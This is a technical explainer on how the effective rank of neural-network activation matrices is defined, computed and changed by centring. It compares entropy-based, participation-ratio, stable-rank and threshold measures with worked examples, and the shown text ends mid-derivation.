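# Effective rank of neural activation matrices: definitions, centring and interpretation

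## Hidden states as a matrix: singular values, energy and the mean

The effective rank of an activation matrix estimates how many directions a neural network uses to represent its inputs. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) used such an estimate in *RankMe* to choose between trained image models without labelled data. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked one during the training of language models in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. The result depends on the formula and on whether the analyst first subtracts the average vector from the data. That subtraction alone can change the result from about 1 to several hundred.

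### From hidden states to rows

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another, called a hidden state. A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes one hidden state for every token at every layer. All the hidden states at a layer have the same length d, so each is a point in d-dimensional space. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) examines models with d ranging from 1,600 for GPT-2 XL to 4,096 for Llama-3-8B. Stacking n hidden states, one per row, gives the n by d activation matrix X.

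Researchers differ on what each row of the matrix represents. In *SliceGPT*, a method for shrinking language models, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) give every token of the input its own row. Li and colleagues use one row per sequence, the hidden state of the last token at the last layer, because the model predicts the next token from that vector. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) use the tokens of a single prompt as the rows for one measure. For another, each row is the average of one prompt's tokens. In speech research, *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (2025) describes a variant that sums all the vectors of an utterance into one row.

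These choices constrain the result whichever formula is used. The rank of X cannot exceed the smaller of n and d, so the matrix for a 200-token prompt has rank at most 200, even if the model's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates. The choice of tokens also affects what the average row represents. Over one prompt, it includes whatever the tokens have in common, perhaps the subject of the text. Averaging over thousands of unrelated prompts cancels most of that and leaves what is common to nearly all the model's inputs.

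Exact rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is of little use on such data. If a thousand hidden states lie on a single line through the origin, their matrix has rank 1. Adding independent random noise of one part in a million to every coordinate raises the rank to the smaller of n and d, even though the points still lie almost exactly on the line. A useful measure must reflect how far the points extend in each direction, which the singular value decomposition provides.

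### Singular values and energy

Take a unit vector v, that is, a direction. The product Xv lists the position of every row along v, and ‖Xv‖², the sum of the squares of those positions, measures how much of the data lies along that direction. The first right singular vector v₁ is the direction that makes this sum as large as possible. The first singular value σ₁ is the square root of the sum, ‖Xv₁‖. The second singular vector v₂ does the same among all directions perpendicular to v₁, and so on. Written as a factorisation,

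X = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the columns of V are the directions vᵢ, the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values in descending order, and uᵢ lists the positions of the rows along vᵢ, rescaled to unit length.

Killian (2026) gives an equivalent description in *Foundations of Data Science (Blum et al 2020)*, a set of notes on a textbook chapter. The first k singular vectors span the k-dimensional subspace through the origin that best fits the points. By Pythagoras, the squared length of a row equals its squared position along a line through the origin plus its squared distance from that line. The lengths are fixed, so maximising the sum of squared positions minimises the sum of squared distances. All the problems with the mean arise because the subspace must pass through the origin, wherever the points are.

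The energy of X is the sum of its squared entries, and it equals the sum of its squared singular values:

‖X‖² = Σ xᵢⱼ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + …

Both sides add up the squared lengths of the rows, once along the original coordinates and once along the singular directions. The fraction σᵢ²/‖X‖² is the share of the energy in direction i. According to lecture notes from Duke University, if one keeps only the first k directions, the squared error is the energy in the remaining directions, which is the sum of their σᵢ², and no other matrix of rank k comes closer to the original.

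Exact rank is the number of non-zero singular values. Garrido and colleagues reject it as too rigid, since round-off error alone can change it. The usual fix is to count only singular values above a cutoff, which is σ₁ times the larger dimension of the matrix times a constant of about 10⁻⁷ for 32-bit numbers. For the 25,600 rows that Garrido and colleagues use, the cutoff is about 0.26 per cent of σ₁. This is suitable for rounding error but doesn't remove noise above the cutoff, and choosing a higher cutoff would be a matter of judgement. The cutoff also scales with σ₁, so anything that inflates σ₁, such as a large mean, can push small directions out of the count.

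Many papers work with eigenvalues instead. The connection is short. Since X = UΣVᵀ and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors,

XᵀX vᵢ = σᵢ² vᵢ.

The directions vᵢ are the eigenvectors of XᵀX, and the squared singular values are its eigenvalues. Dividing by n gives the second-moment matrix M = XᵀX/n, whose eigenvalues σᵢ²/n add up to the average squared length of a row. Skean and colleagues use the n by n matrix XXᵀ for convenience, since it has the same non-zero eigenvalues as XᵀX. Some rank formulas use σᵢ and others use σᵢ², and this choice affects the result.

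### Subtracting the average row

The average row μ has d entries, each the average of one column of X. Column centring subtracts μ from every row. With **1** for a column of n ones, the centred matrix is

X₀ = X − **1**μᵀ,

and each of its columns has mean zero. Geometrically, the whole cloud of points slides until its centre of gravity sits at the origin. No distance between two points changes.

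The covariance matrix is the second-moment matrix of the centred data, C = X₀ᵀX₀/n. Multiplying out the product leaves a simple relation, which Honeine (2014), in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*, takes as the starting point for a comparison of centred and uncentred methods:

C = M − μμᵀ.

Centring thus removes a single matrix of rank one. (Honeine stores data points as columns, so the transposes sit on the other side there.) Summing the diagonals and multiplying by n gives the matching statement about energy,

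‖X‖² = ‖X₀‖² + n‖μ‖².

The energy of the data, ‖X‖², is the sum of the energy of the variation around the mean and the energy of the mean, n‖μ‖². The mean share s = n‖μ‖²/‖X‖² is the fraction of the total energy that comes from the mean. It is 0 when the data are centred on the origin and 1 when all rows are identical.

Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n, which multiplies every eigenvalue by the same factor and so doesn't change its share of the total. Centring lowers the maximum rank by only one, from n to n − 1, when the matrix has no more rows than columns, as Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) note in *Principal component analysis*.

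Principal component analysis, the standard statistical method for finding the main axes of a dataset, is the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the column-centred matrix. Jolliffe and Cadima regret that some fields reserve the name "SVD" for the uncentred version, since the decomposition applies to either matrix. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, point out that the covariance function in the statistical language R subtracts the mean automatically, while a user who computes the SVD has to do it by hand. They also complain that some textbooks cover this step only with a phrase such as "assume the data is centered".

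The same phrase appears in work on language models, where Li and colleagues define their covariance matrix as FᵀF/M, for a matrix F with M rows, "assuming the features are centered". If F contains raw hidden states, whose mean has not been subtracted, this formula gives the second-moment matrix instead. Skean and colleagues define their entropy on the product of the hidden-state matrix with its transpose, without centring. Interpretability research also uses both conventions. Feucht (2026), in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, observes that ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a language model, uses an uncentred product of 100,000 sampled vectors, whereas LEACE, a method for erasing a concept from hidden states, uses the covariance matrix. When a paper on activations uses the word "covariance", it therefore helps to check whether the mean was subtracted.

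### What LayerNorm subtracts

Most language models contain a normalisation step between their blocks, and in many of them that step is LayerNorm. LayerNorm also subtracts a mean, but it computes that mean within a single hidden state rather than across hidden states. It averages the state's d coordinates, subtracts the average from each coordinate and divides by their standard deviation. It then applies a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Gupta and colleagues show that the subtraction removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1), which is the same for every model and every input.

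Two rows are enough to see the difference. Take the hidden states (3, 1) and (5, 3).

- Averaging inside each vector gives 2 and 4. After subtraction both rows are (1, −1). They are now identical, and the mean share is 1.
- Averaging down the columns gives the mean row (4, 2). After subtraction the rows are (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and the mean share is 0.

In this case LayerNorm's subtraction removes all the variation between the rows and leaves only their shared mean, whereas column centring removes the mean and leaves the variation. Ashkboos and colleagues write LayerNorm's subtraction as multiplication of X on the right by I − **11**ᵀ/d, where **1** is a column of d ones. Column centring multiplies X on the left by I − **11**ᵀ/n, where **1** has n ones. LayerNorm's learned shift makes it differ further from column centring, because it adds the same vector to every row and therefore to μ.

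Batch normalisation is the operation inside networks that resembles column centring, because it subtracts each coordinate's mean over many inputs. Gupta and colleagues explain that the network can still learn a shift that puts the mean back.

Many newer models, including the Llama family, use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean of a vector's coordinates. Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced it in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. It divides each coordinate by the root mean square of the vector, then applies a learned scale. They found results comparable to LayerNorm's with 7 to 64 per cent less running time. Researchers still dispute whether subtracting the mean helps training. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) reports that LayerNorm keeps the length of the last layer's input within a narrower range than RMSNorm does.

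The dispute hardly matters for measuring rank. Gupta and colleagues passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models, five with LayerNorm and two with RMSNorm, and found that the hidden states of both groups had, on average, almost no component along the all-ones direction before normalization. LayerNorm's subtraction can cancel a shared mean only if that mean points along this one direction out of d. An analyst who wants to remove a mean that points in any other direction has to subtract it separately.

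### A cloud of points in the plane

For example, the four points (10, −2), (10, 2), (9, 0) and (11, 0) form a small cloud in the plane, centred on their mean μ = (10, 0) and taller than it is wide.

Without centring, the second-moment matrix is diagonal, with entries of 100.5 for the horizontal direction and 2 for the vertical. The first singular direction is horizontal, pointing from the origin towards the cloud, and holds 98 per cent of the energy. Centring reduces the horizontal entry by ‖μ‖² = 100, to 0.5, and leaves the vertical entry at 2. The first direction is then vertical, along the cloud's longest axis, and holds 80 per cent of the energy. The mean can determine the first uncentred direction even when the cloud is close to the origin. If the cloud slides along the horizontal axis, that direction switches from vertical to horizontal once the centre is more than about 1.22 units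 from the origin, which is less than the cloud's half-height.

The mean in this example lies along one of the cloud's axes. Moving the same cloud to (10, 10) gives a more typical case.

| Matrix | Eigenvalues | First direction | Its share of the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-moment, centre at (10, 0) | 100.5 and 2 | horizontal, towards the cloud | 98.0% |
| Second-moment, centre at (10, 10) | 201.25 and 1.25 | 45.2° above horizontal, towards the cloud | 99.4% |
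| Covariance, either centre | 2 and 0.5 | vertical, the cloud's long axis | 80.0% |

The first direction is now a fifth of a degree away from the mean, which lies at 45°. The second direction has to be perpendicular to the first, so it runs diagonally across the cloud, and its eigenvalue of 1.25 matches neither of the true variances. A common shortcut is to skip centring and discard the first singular vector. Here that would remove almost all of the mean but still misrepresent the shape of the cloud.

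Kim and You prove a bound on how far the first direction can stray from the mean. If θ is the angle between them, and λmax and λmin are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, their result amounts to

sin²θ ≤ (λmax − λmin)/‖μ‖².

The second moment along the direction of μ is at least λmin + ‖μ‖², while along a direction at angle θ from μ it is at most λmax + ‖μ‖²cos²θ. The first singular direction has the largest second moment, so it cannot lie at an angle where the second bound is below the first. For the cloud at (10, 10), this guarantees an angle below 5°, which is loose but sufficient. Kim and You's suggestion that more data makes their condition easier to meet seems doubtful, because they state the condition with squared singular values, which also grow with n. For rows from a fixed distribution, the ratio barely changes with n, and whether the condition holds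 depends on the length of the mean relative to the spread.

Centred and uncentred analyses can find similar directions and still give different effective ranks, because effective rank depends only on how the energy divides among the directions, not on where they point. Kim and You plotted the iris dataset, four measurements on each of 150 flowers, both ways and got very similar pictures, with most points slightly displaced. Jolliffe and Cadima likewise describe the two sets of eigenvectors as closer than one might expect, particularly when the mean is large. With the cloud at (10, 0), both analyses find the same two directions, horizontal and vertical, but the leading direction's share of the energy is 98 per cent in one and 80 per cent in the other.

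## Five ways to turn a spectrum into a rank

Every formula for effective rank takes the list of singular values and returns one number, which depends only on how the energy is divided among the singular directions. It is uncontroversial that the rank should be 1 if one direction holds all the energy and about k if k directions share it equally. Activation matrices usually fall between these cases, with a few large singular values and many small ones, so the result depends on how much weight the formula gives to the small singular values.

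Researchers mostly use five formulas. In the table, pᵢ = σᵢ²/‖X‖² is direction i's share of the energy, and aᵢ = σᵢ/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …) is its share of the sum of the singular values. The last column gives each formula's value for a matrix with singular values 10, 3, 1, 1 and 1, whose exact rank is 5.

| Measure | Formula | Most sensitive to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular-value entropy rank | exp(−Σ aᵢ ln aᵢ) | the number of small directions | 3.09 |
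| Eigenvalue entropy rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) | large directions, and small ones if they hold a fair share of the energy together | 1.54 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσᵢ²)²/Σσᵢ⁴ = 1/Σpᵢ² | the few largest directions | 1.24 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ²/σ₁² = 1/p₁ | the largest direction alone | 1.12 |
| Energy-threshold rank | smallest k with p₁ + … + pₖ ≥ τ | the chosen threshold τ | k90 = 2, k99 = 4 |

All five measures lie between 1 and the exact rank. The energy-threshold rank is always a whole number, while the others can take any value in that range.

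Two of the formulas use Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which measures how evenly a total is divided into shares pᵢ. The entropy is 0 when one share is the whole total and ln k when there are k equal shares, so its exponential is 1 in the first case and k in the second.

The arithmetic for the example is short. The squared singular values are 100, 9, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 112.

- The stable rank is 112/100 = 1.12.
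- The participation ratio is 112² divided by the sum of the fourth powers, or 12,544/10,084 = 1.24.
- The energy shares are 89.3, 8.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 per cent. Their entropy is 0.43, and exp(0.43) = 1.54.
- The singular values themselves add up to 16, which gives shares of 62.5, 18.75, 6.25, 6.25 and 6.25 per cent. Their entropy is 1.13, and the exponential is 3.09.
- The first direction falls just short of 90 per cent of the energy, so k90 is 2. Three directions hold 98.2 per cent and four hold 99.1 per cent, so k99 is 4.

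Much of the disagreement comes from squaring the singular values. The three smallest directions account for 19 per cent of the sum of the singular values but only 2.7 per cent of the energy, which is the sum of the squared singular values.

### Roy and Vetterli's effective rank

The name "effective rank" for the singular-value entropy rank comes from signal processing. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, wanted to find parameter values at which a matrix loses rank. Gradient methods cannot minimise an integer, so engineers usually minimised a single small singular value. That approach is sensitive to noise and requires knowing the target rank in advance. In a test problem with two diffusing sources, the smallest singular value and the effective rank both identified the correct parameter when the data were clean. With noise added, the smallest singular value gave almost no indication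 of the answer, but the effective rank still worked.

Roy and Vetterli prove that their measure lies between 1 and the exact rank. It equals 1 only when exactly one singular value is non-zero, and equals the exact rank only when all the non-zero singular values are the same. Both bounds hold because the entropy of r shares lies between 0 and ln r.

Multiplying the matrix by a non-zero constant doesn't change the measure, because the constant cancels in each share. Transposing or rotating the matrix doesn't change it either, because neither operation affects the singular values. For hidden states, the measure therefore doesn't depend on the overall scale of the activations or the choice of perpendicular axes. The same is true of the other four measures, for the same reasons.

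Roy and Vetterli prove that for positive semidefinite matrices, which include covariance matrices, the effective rank of A + B is at most the sum of the two effective ranks, as with exact rank. They leave open whether this holds for matrices in general, so an analyst can't use their result to bound the effective rank of a sum of two activation matrices, such as a layer's input and the update the layer adds to it.

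One of their examples shows how the effective rank can fall while the exact rank stays the same. It uses a 4 by 4 correlation matrix with a parameter ρ that controls how strongly the variables are correlated. At ρ = 0 both ranks are 4. At ρ = 0.5 the exact rank is still 4, but the effective rank is 3.08. As ρ approaches 1, the effective rank approaches 1.

They also interpret the number as a count of significant dimensions, using L. L. Campbell's 1960 result on the "coefficient rate" of a random signal. The construction has four steps.

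1. Take a random vector with mean zero whose variances along its M principal directions are σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_M.
2. Draw R independent copies of it and form all the products that take one coordinate from each copy. Expanded along the principal directions, this array has M^R coefficients, one for every way of choosing a direction from each copy.
3. Keep only the K coefficients with the largest variance and drop the rest.
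4. Let R grow. Campbell showed that the relative error can vanish with a K that grows like the R-th power of the effective rank.

In the example, this means keeping roughly 3.09^R of the 5^R coefficients, or a factor of 3.09 per vector. These are enough because most of the total variance lies in combinations that use each direction in rough proportion to its share aᵢ, and such combinations are a small fraction of all those possible.

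Campbell's argument gives a different count when applied to hidden states. The vectors in step 1 have variances σᵢ, because Roy and Vetterli give them the covariance matrix √(AA*), the matrix square root of A times its conjugate transpose. The rows of a centred activation matrix have variances σᵢ²/n, so the argument uses the shares of the squared singular values and gives the eigenvalue entropy rank, which is 1.54 in the example. The singular-value version is still a valid summary of a spectrum, but it isn't the number of significant dimensions in the data in Campbell's sense.

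### Why the results come in this order

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count species. A forest with five tree species, one of which makes up 89 per cent of the trees, is less diverse than the number five suggests. Their standard solution, which dates from a 1973 paper by M. O. Hill, is a family of effective numbers. If pᵢ is the share of species i, the Hill number of order q is

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)).

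Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes the main members. Order 0 is the number of species present. Order 1 is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, taken as a limit because the formula is undefined at q = 1. Order 2 is 1/Σpᵢ², and infinite order is one over the largest share. If we replace species with singular directions and shares of trees with shares of energy, these become the exact rank, the eigenvalue entropy rank, the participation ratio and the stable rank, respectively.

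Each Hill number is one over an average share, with each share weighted by itself. Order 0 uses the harmonic mean, order 1 the geometric mean and order 2 the arithmetic mean, while infinite order takes the largest share. For any set of positive shares, these averages never decrease as the order rises. In the example they are 0.20, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.89, and their reciprocals are 5, 1.54, 1.24 and 1.12. A low order thus gives more weight to rare species and a high order to dominant ones, as *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) also notes.

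*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), a paper on measuring diversity in machine learning, reports Leinster's proof that only Hill numbers satisfy a list of axioms that ecologists have proposed for diversity measures. The axioms don't fix the order q, so they don't determine which of the three eigenvalue measures to use. Singular directions are perpendicular to one another, so the paper's objection that Hill numbers ignore how similar the species are doesn't apply here.

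The energy-threshold rank is outside the family. If 100 directions hold equal energy, every Hill number is 100 but k90 is 90.

The singular-value entropy rank is a Hill number of order 1 too, but for the shares aᵢ, which are proportional to the square roots of the energy shares. Taking square roots makes the shares more even, so the result is at least as large as the eigenvalue entropy rank. A proof goes through the quantity (Σσᵢ)²/Σσᵢ², which is 256/112 = 2.29 in the example. This is the Hill number of order 2 for the shares aᵢ, so it cannot exceed the singular-value entropy rank, which has order 1. It is also the Hill number of order ½ for the energy shares, so it cannot be below the eigenvalue entropy rank. For every matrix, then,

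stable rank ≤ participation ratio ≤ eigenvalue entropy rank ≤ singular-value entropy rank ≤ exact rank.

The participation ratio is never more than the square of the stable rank, because Σσᵢ⁴ is at least σ₁⁴. If the stable rank is close to 1, the participation ratio must be too. The entropy ranks have no such upper bound. Suppose one direction holds 90 per cent of the energy and 1,000 others share the remaining 10 per cent equally. The stable rank is then 1.11, the participation ratio 1.23, the eigenvalue entropy rank 2.76 and the singular-value entropy rank 738.

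The participation ratio and the eigenvalue entropy rank can give very different estimates of dimensionality in language models, although *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) derives the inequality between them from Jensen's inequality and concludes that they characterise dimensionality similarly. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) computed both on the same centred data from the feed-forward layers of small LLaMA-style models. These layers expand each hidden state into a wider vector and then compress it again, and the measurements describe the wide vectors. In the widest version of their 250-million-parameter model, where the vectors have 6,144 coordinates, the participation ratio was 80 (about 1 per cent of the dimensions) and the eigenvalue entropy rank was 1,777 (29 per cent).

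Jha and Reagen treat the gap between the eigenvalue entropy rank and the participation ratio as informative. They trained models of three sizes with eight layer widths each and fitted a power law in width to each measure. The entropy rank grew almost in proportion to width, with exponents between 0.87 and 1.07, while the participation ratio grew more slowly, with exponents between 0.41 and 0.60. They infer that widening a layer mostly adds directions with little energy. However, eight widths are few for such a fit, and the reported confidence intervals for the two exponents overlap at all three model sizes, so the difference in growth is much less well supported than the difference in the measures' values.

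Another way to use the disagreement is to require two measures to agree. Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, count a network's representation as permanently collapsed only if its stable rank stays at or below 1.05 and its singular-value entropy rank ends at or below 1.5. They require both because the stable rank alone can't distinguish a complete collapse from a moderately low rank. The example spectrum's stable rank of 1.12 is just above the first threshold, but its singular-value entropy rank of 3.09 is well above the second.

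### RankMe and matrix-based entropy

RankMe, the criterion that Garrido and colleagues use to compare image models without labels, is the singular-value entropy rank with one small change. They add a constant ε to each share:

RankMe(X) = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), with qᵢ = σᵢ/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …) + ε.

The constant ε keeps the logarithm finite when a singular value is zero, and is about 10⁻⁷ for 32-bit numbers. Its effect is tiny; for example, a matrix with 2,048 columns and identical rows gets a RankMe of about 1.003 instead of 1.

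The rows are embeddings, here the outputs of an extra network that sits on top of the image model only during training. The formula uses the embedding matrix without centring its columns. Garrido and colleagues chose this formula partly because it needs no cutoff for small singular values. They advise using it only to compare runs of the same training method, since rank is not the only thing that affects performance.

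The measure that Skean and colleagues use, matrix-based entropy, starts from the energy shares pᵢ of the uncentred matrix. The entropy of order α is

S_α(X) = ln(Σ pᵢ^α)/(1 − α),

which is the logarithm of the Hill number of order α. Skean and colleagues mostly take the limit α = 1, where exp(S₁) is the eigenvalue entropy rank. At α = 2 the exponential is the participation ratio, and one can compute it without finding any eigenvalues, because the sum of the squared eigenvalues of XXᵀ equals the sum of its squared entries.

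Papers often report S₁ rather than its exponential, so an entropy of 0.43 and a rank of 1.54 can describe the same spectrum. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) uses S₁ to choose which layers of a large language model supply hidden states to a small draft model, which predicts upcoming tokens to speed up generation.

Skean and colleagues state two results about these quantities backwards in their preprint. Smaller eigenvalues contribute more to the entropy when α is smaller, not larger. Roy and Vetterli's effective rank is at least exp(S₁), not at most exp(S₁) as the preprint's theorem states. For example, the singular values 10, 3, 1, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 3.09, while exp(S₁) is 1.54. The proof scales both the singular values and the eigenvalues to sum to 1 while also taking each eigenvalue to be the square of a singular value, which is possible only if there is a single non-zero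 value.

The slip matters because Skean and colleagues take the theorem to mean that a large effective rank implies high entropy. The spectrum with one dominant direction and 1,000 small ones has an effective rank of 738 by Roy and Vetterli's formula, but its exp(S₁) is only 2.76. A high RankMe score therefore doesn't guarantee high matrix-based entropy.

### One name for several formulas

Part of the confusion over names comes from Roy and Vetterli's paper. Their definition applies to any matrix, but they illustrate it with the covariance matrix of two strongly correlated variables. The singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, which are proportional to the squared singular values of the centred data. Applying the definition to X therefore gives the singular-value entropy rank, while applying it to XᵀX gives the eigenvalue entropy rank. For the example spectrum, these ranks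 are 3.09 and 1.54 respectively.

Both readings are in use. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues apply the 2007 formula to the activation matrix itself in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025). They compute the rank for each batch of tokens, average over batches and divide by the number of coordinates, and they find that this normalised rank falls as models get larger. Gowda and Mittal also use the singular-value version, as do Li and colleagues, who report RankMe as "effective rank".

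*Latent Object Permanence* (2026) defines effective rank as the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of a centred covariance matrix. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* attributes an eigenvalue formula to Roy and Vetterli. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (Truong and Phan, 2026) uses "effective rank" to mean the participation ratio.

The formulas also have other names. Jha and Reagen call the participation ratio "hard rank" and the eigenvalue entropy rank "soft rank". *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) calls the eigenvalue entropy rank "effective dimension" and credits Hill.

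The "effective rank" of the spectrum 10, 3, 1, 1, 1 could thus be 3.09, 1.54 or 1.24, depending on the paper. Column centring adds more variation, because it changes the five measures by different amounts. Readers have to check whether the shares come from σᵢ or σᵢ², because a citation of Roy and Vetterli isn't enough to identify the formula.

### Thresholds and slowly decaying tails

The energy-threshold rank looks like the easiest of the five to interpret, since k90 directions reproduce 90 per cent of the energy. Its weakness is that the threshold can turn a small change in a singular value into a jump in rank. In the example, k90 drops from 2 to 1 if the largest singular value rises from 10 to 10.4. Such jumps are small with five directions, but in a real activation matrix they can be in the hundreds.

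Whether they do depends on how fast the spectrum decays. If each singular value is half the one before, k90 is 2, k99 is 4 and k99.9 is 5, however many directions there are. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) studies matrices that describe networks, such as graphs of connected neurons. It proves that if the singular values fall exponentially, the stable rank and the singular-value entropy rank also stay bounded as the matrix grows.

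The eigenvalues of transformer activations decay much more slowly. They roughly follow a power law, in which the j-th eigenvalue is proportional to j^(−α), and form a straight line with slope −α on a plot with logarithmic axes. When α = 1, the energy in the first k directions grows like the logarithm of k. With 3,072 directions, each doubling of k then adds about 8 per cent of the total, so raising the threshold from 90 to 98 per cent doubles the measured rank.

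The next table gives approximate results for exact power-law spectra with 3,072 directions.

| Exponent α | Stable rank | Participation ratio | k90 | k95 | k99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20.5 | 185 | 2,000 | 2,490 | 2,950 |
| 1.0 | 8.6 | 45 | 1,300 | 2,000 | 2,820 |
| 1.2 | 4.6 | 15 | 470 | 1,100 | 2,460 |
| 1.5 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 46 | 150 | 1,050 |

These values agree with the shares of energy that Jha and Reagen tabulate for synthetic spectra of the same size. At α = 1, for example, the first tenth of the directions holds 73 per cent of the energy and the first half holds 92 per cent. The entropy rank at α = 1 is about 361 when computed from eigenvalues and about 2,360 when computed from singular values. The same power-law spectrum can therefore have a rank of 9 or more than 2,000, depending on the formula.

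Published exponents fall in the part of this range where thresholds matter most. *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2025) reports exponents below 1 for hidden activations, rising gradually from layer to layer and during fine-tuning. Jha and Reagen put the exponent for typical LLaMA feed-forward activations at about 1.1 to 1.3. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports exponents of about 1.2 to 1.3 for activation covariance matrices, increasing with depth but decreasing during training.

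The disagreement over whether α is above or below 1 is hard to resolve because the studies cover different parts of the network and the exponent depends on which eigenvalues are fitted. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) fit the line only to eigenvalues 100–200 in 12-layer models, 200–400 in 36-layer models and 400–800 in 48-layer models. They use later eigenvalues for larger models because they expect those models to have learned more directions, and they want to measure the tail beyond those directions. Early in training, their exponents ranged from roughly 0.6 to 1.0. An exponent fitted this way gives little information about the first few eigenvalues, which largely determine the stable rank and the participation ratio.

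The uncertainty in k90 is considerable. As α rises from 0.8 to 1.2, both within the published range, k90 falls from about 2,000 to 470. Truong and Phan deal with the choice of threshold by reporting the ranks at 90, 95, 99 and 99.9 per cent alongside the participation ratio. This at least shows how heavy the tail is.

Layer width also affects the result. If α is below 1, k90 approaches a fixed fraction of the number of directions, so a layer twice as wide with the same spectral shape has roughly twice the rank. If α is above 1, k90 levels off, but for α = 1.2 the limit is about 57,000 directions. At any width below that, a wider layer will have a higher k90 simply because its spectrum has a longer tail.

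## What subtracting the mean does to the measured rank

Column centring lowers the exact rank of an activation matrix by at most one, but it can raise an effective rank from about 1 to several hundred. The singular values other than the largest may hardly change, but the total energy does, so each direction's share of it changes too.

### One term of rank one

Each row of X is a centred row plus the mean, so X = X₀ + **1**μᵀ. Multiplying out the product gives four terms:

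XᵀX = X₀ᵀX₀ + X₀ᵀ**1**μᵀ + μ**1**ᵀX₀ + μ(**1**ᵀ**1**)μᵀ.

The two middle terms vanish, because **1**ᵀX₀ lists the column sums of the centred matrix and these are all zero. The product **1**ᵀ**1** is n, which leaves

XᵀX = X₀ᵀX₀ + nμμᵀ.

Dividing by n gives the relation from the first section, M = C + μμᵀ, in which the rank-one term accounts for the lost energy of n‖μ‖². For a single unit vector v, the identity becomes

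‖Xv‖² = ‖X₀v‖² + n(μ·v)².

Centring therefore never adds energy in any direction, and it removes none in directions perpendicular to the mean.

This is enough to show that the two sets of singular values interlace. Write c₁, c₂, … for the singular values of X₀ in descending order. Then

σ₁ ≥ c₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ c₂ ≥ σ₃ ≥ …

Each cⱼ is at most σⱼ because centring does not increase the energy in any direction. For the lower bound, X has energy of at least σⱼ₊₁² along every unit vector in the span of its first j + 1 singular directions. The vectors in that span that are perpendicular to μ form a subspace of at least j dimensions, where X₀ has the same energy as X. X₀ therefore has energy of at least σⱼ₊₁² along every unit vector in this subspace, so cⱼ is at least σⱼ₊₁.

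Honeine proves the same chain from a general theorem about projections. *On Relationships between Uncentred and Column-Centred Principal Component Analysis* (Cadima and Jolliffe, 2009) had earlier derived exact relations and bounds between the eigenvalues of the two analyses. For the four-point cloud centred at (10, 10), the chain is 201.25 ≥ 2 ≥ 1.25 ≥ 0.5.

Kim and You state that the inequalities in the chain are strict if the mean is parallel to the first centred direction. That condition can't be right, because by their own corollary every singular value except the first then stays the same. The inequalities are strict if the centred singular values all differ and the mean has a nonzero component along every centred direction.

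The exact rank of X₀ is therefore either equal to that of X or one less. It is one less when μ is not in the span of the centred rows. With many more tokens than coordinates and a little noise in every coordinate, the centred rows span all d dimensions, so centring leaves the exact rank at d.

### Renormalised shares

Effective rank depends on shares of the energy, and centring shrinks the total from ‖X‖² to (1 − s)‖X‖². If pⱼ is the j-th largest share before centring and qⱼ the j-th largest after it, Honeine's version of interlacing for shares reads

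pⱼ₊₁ ≤ (1 − s)qⱼ ≤ pⱼ.

Suppose the mean is the dominant direction in the earlier spectrum, with 90 per cent of the energy, and 1,000 other directions share the rest equally. Subtracting the mean leaves the singular values of the other directions unchanged, but each one's share of the energy rises from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent because together they now account for all of it. A measure of effective rank that was near 1 therefore rises to 1,000.

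The difficulty also arises outside neural networks. *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026) computes energy-threshold, entropy and stable ranks for the equilibrium states of 17 kinds of dynamics on 14 networks. The states are never negative and share a substantial common level, which may account for most of σ₁, so the paper repeats the calculation after subtracting each node's mean.

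### Rules for a perpendicular mean

The effect has a simple closed form if the mean μ is perpendicular to every direction in which the centred data vary. The direction of μ is then a singular direction of X with energy n‖μ‖², and the other singular values of X are those of the centred data. The energy shares of X are s for the mean and (1 − s)qᵢ for the other directions, where the qᵢ are the energy shares of the centred data.

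For the eigenvalue entropy rank, putting these shares into the entropy formula gives

H = −s ln s − Σ (1 − s)qᵢ ln[(1 − s)qᵢ]
 = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s) − (1 − s) Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ.

The first two terms are the binary entropy h(s), the entropy of a total split into two shares, s and 1 − s. It is 0 when s is 0 or 1 and reaches ln 2 at s = ½. The last term is the centred entropy multiplied by 1 − s. If R₀ is the centred eigenvalue entropy rank and R the uncentred one, taking exponentials gives

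R = exp(h(s)) · R₀^(1−s).

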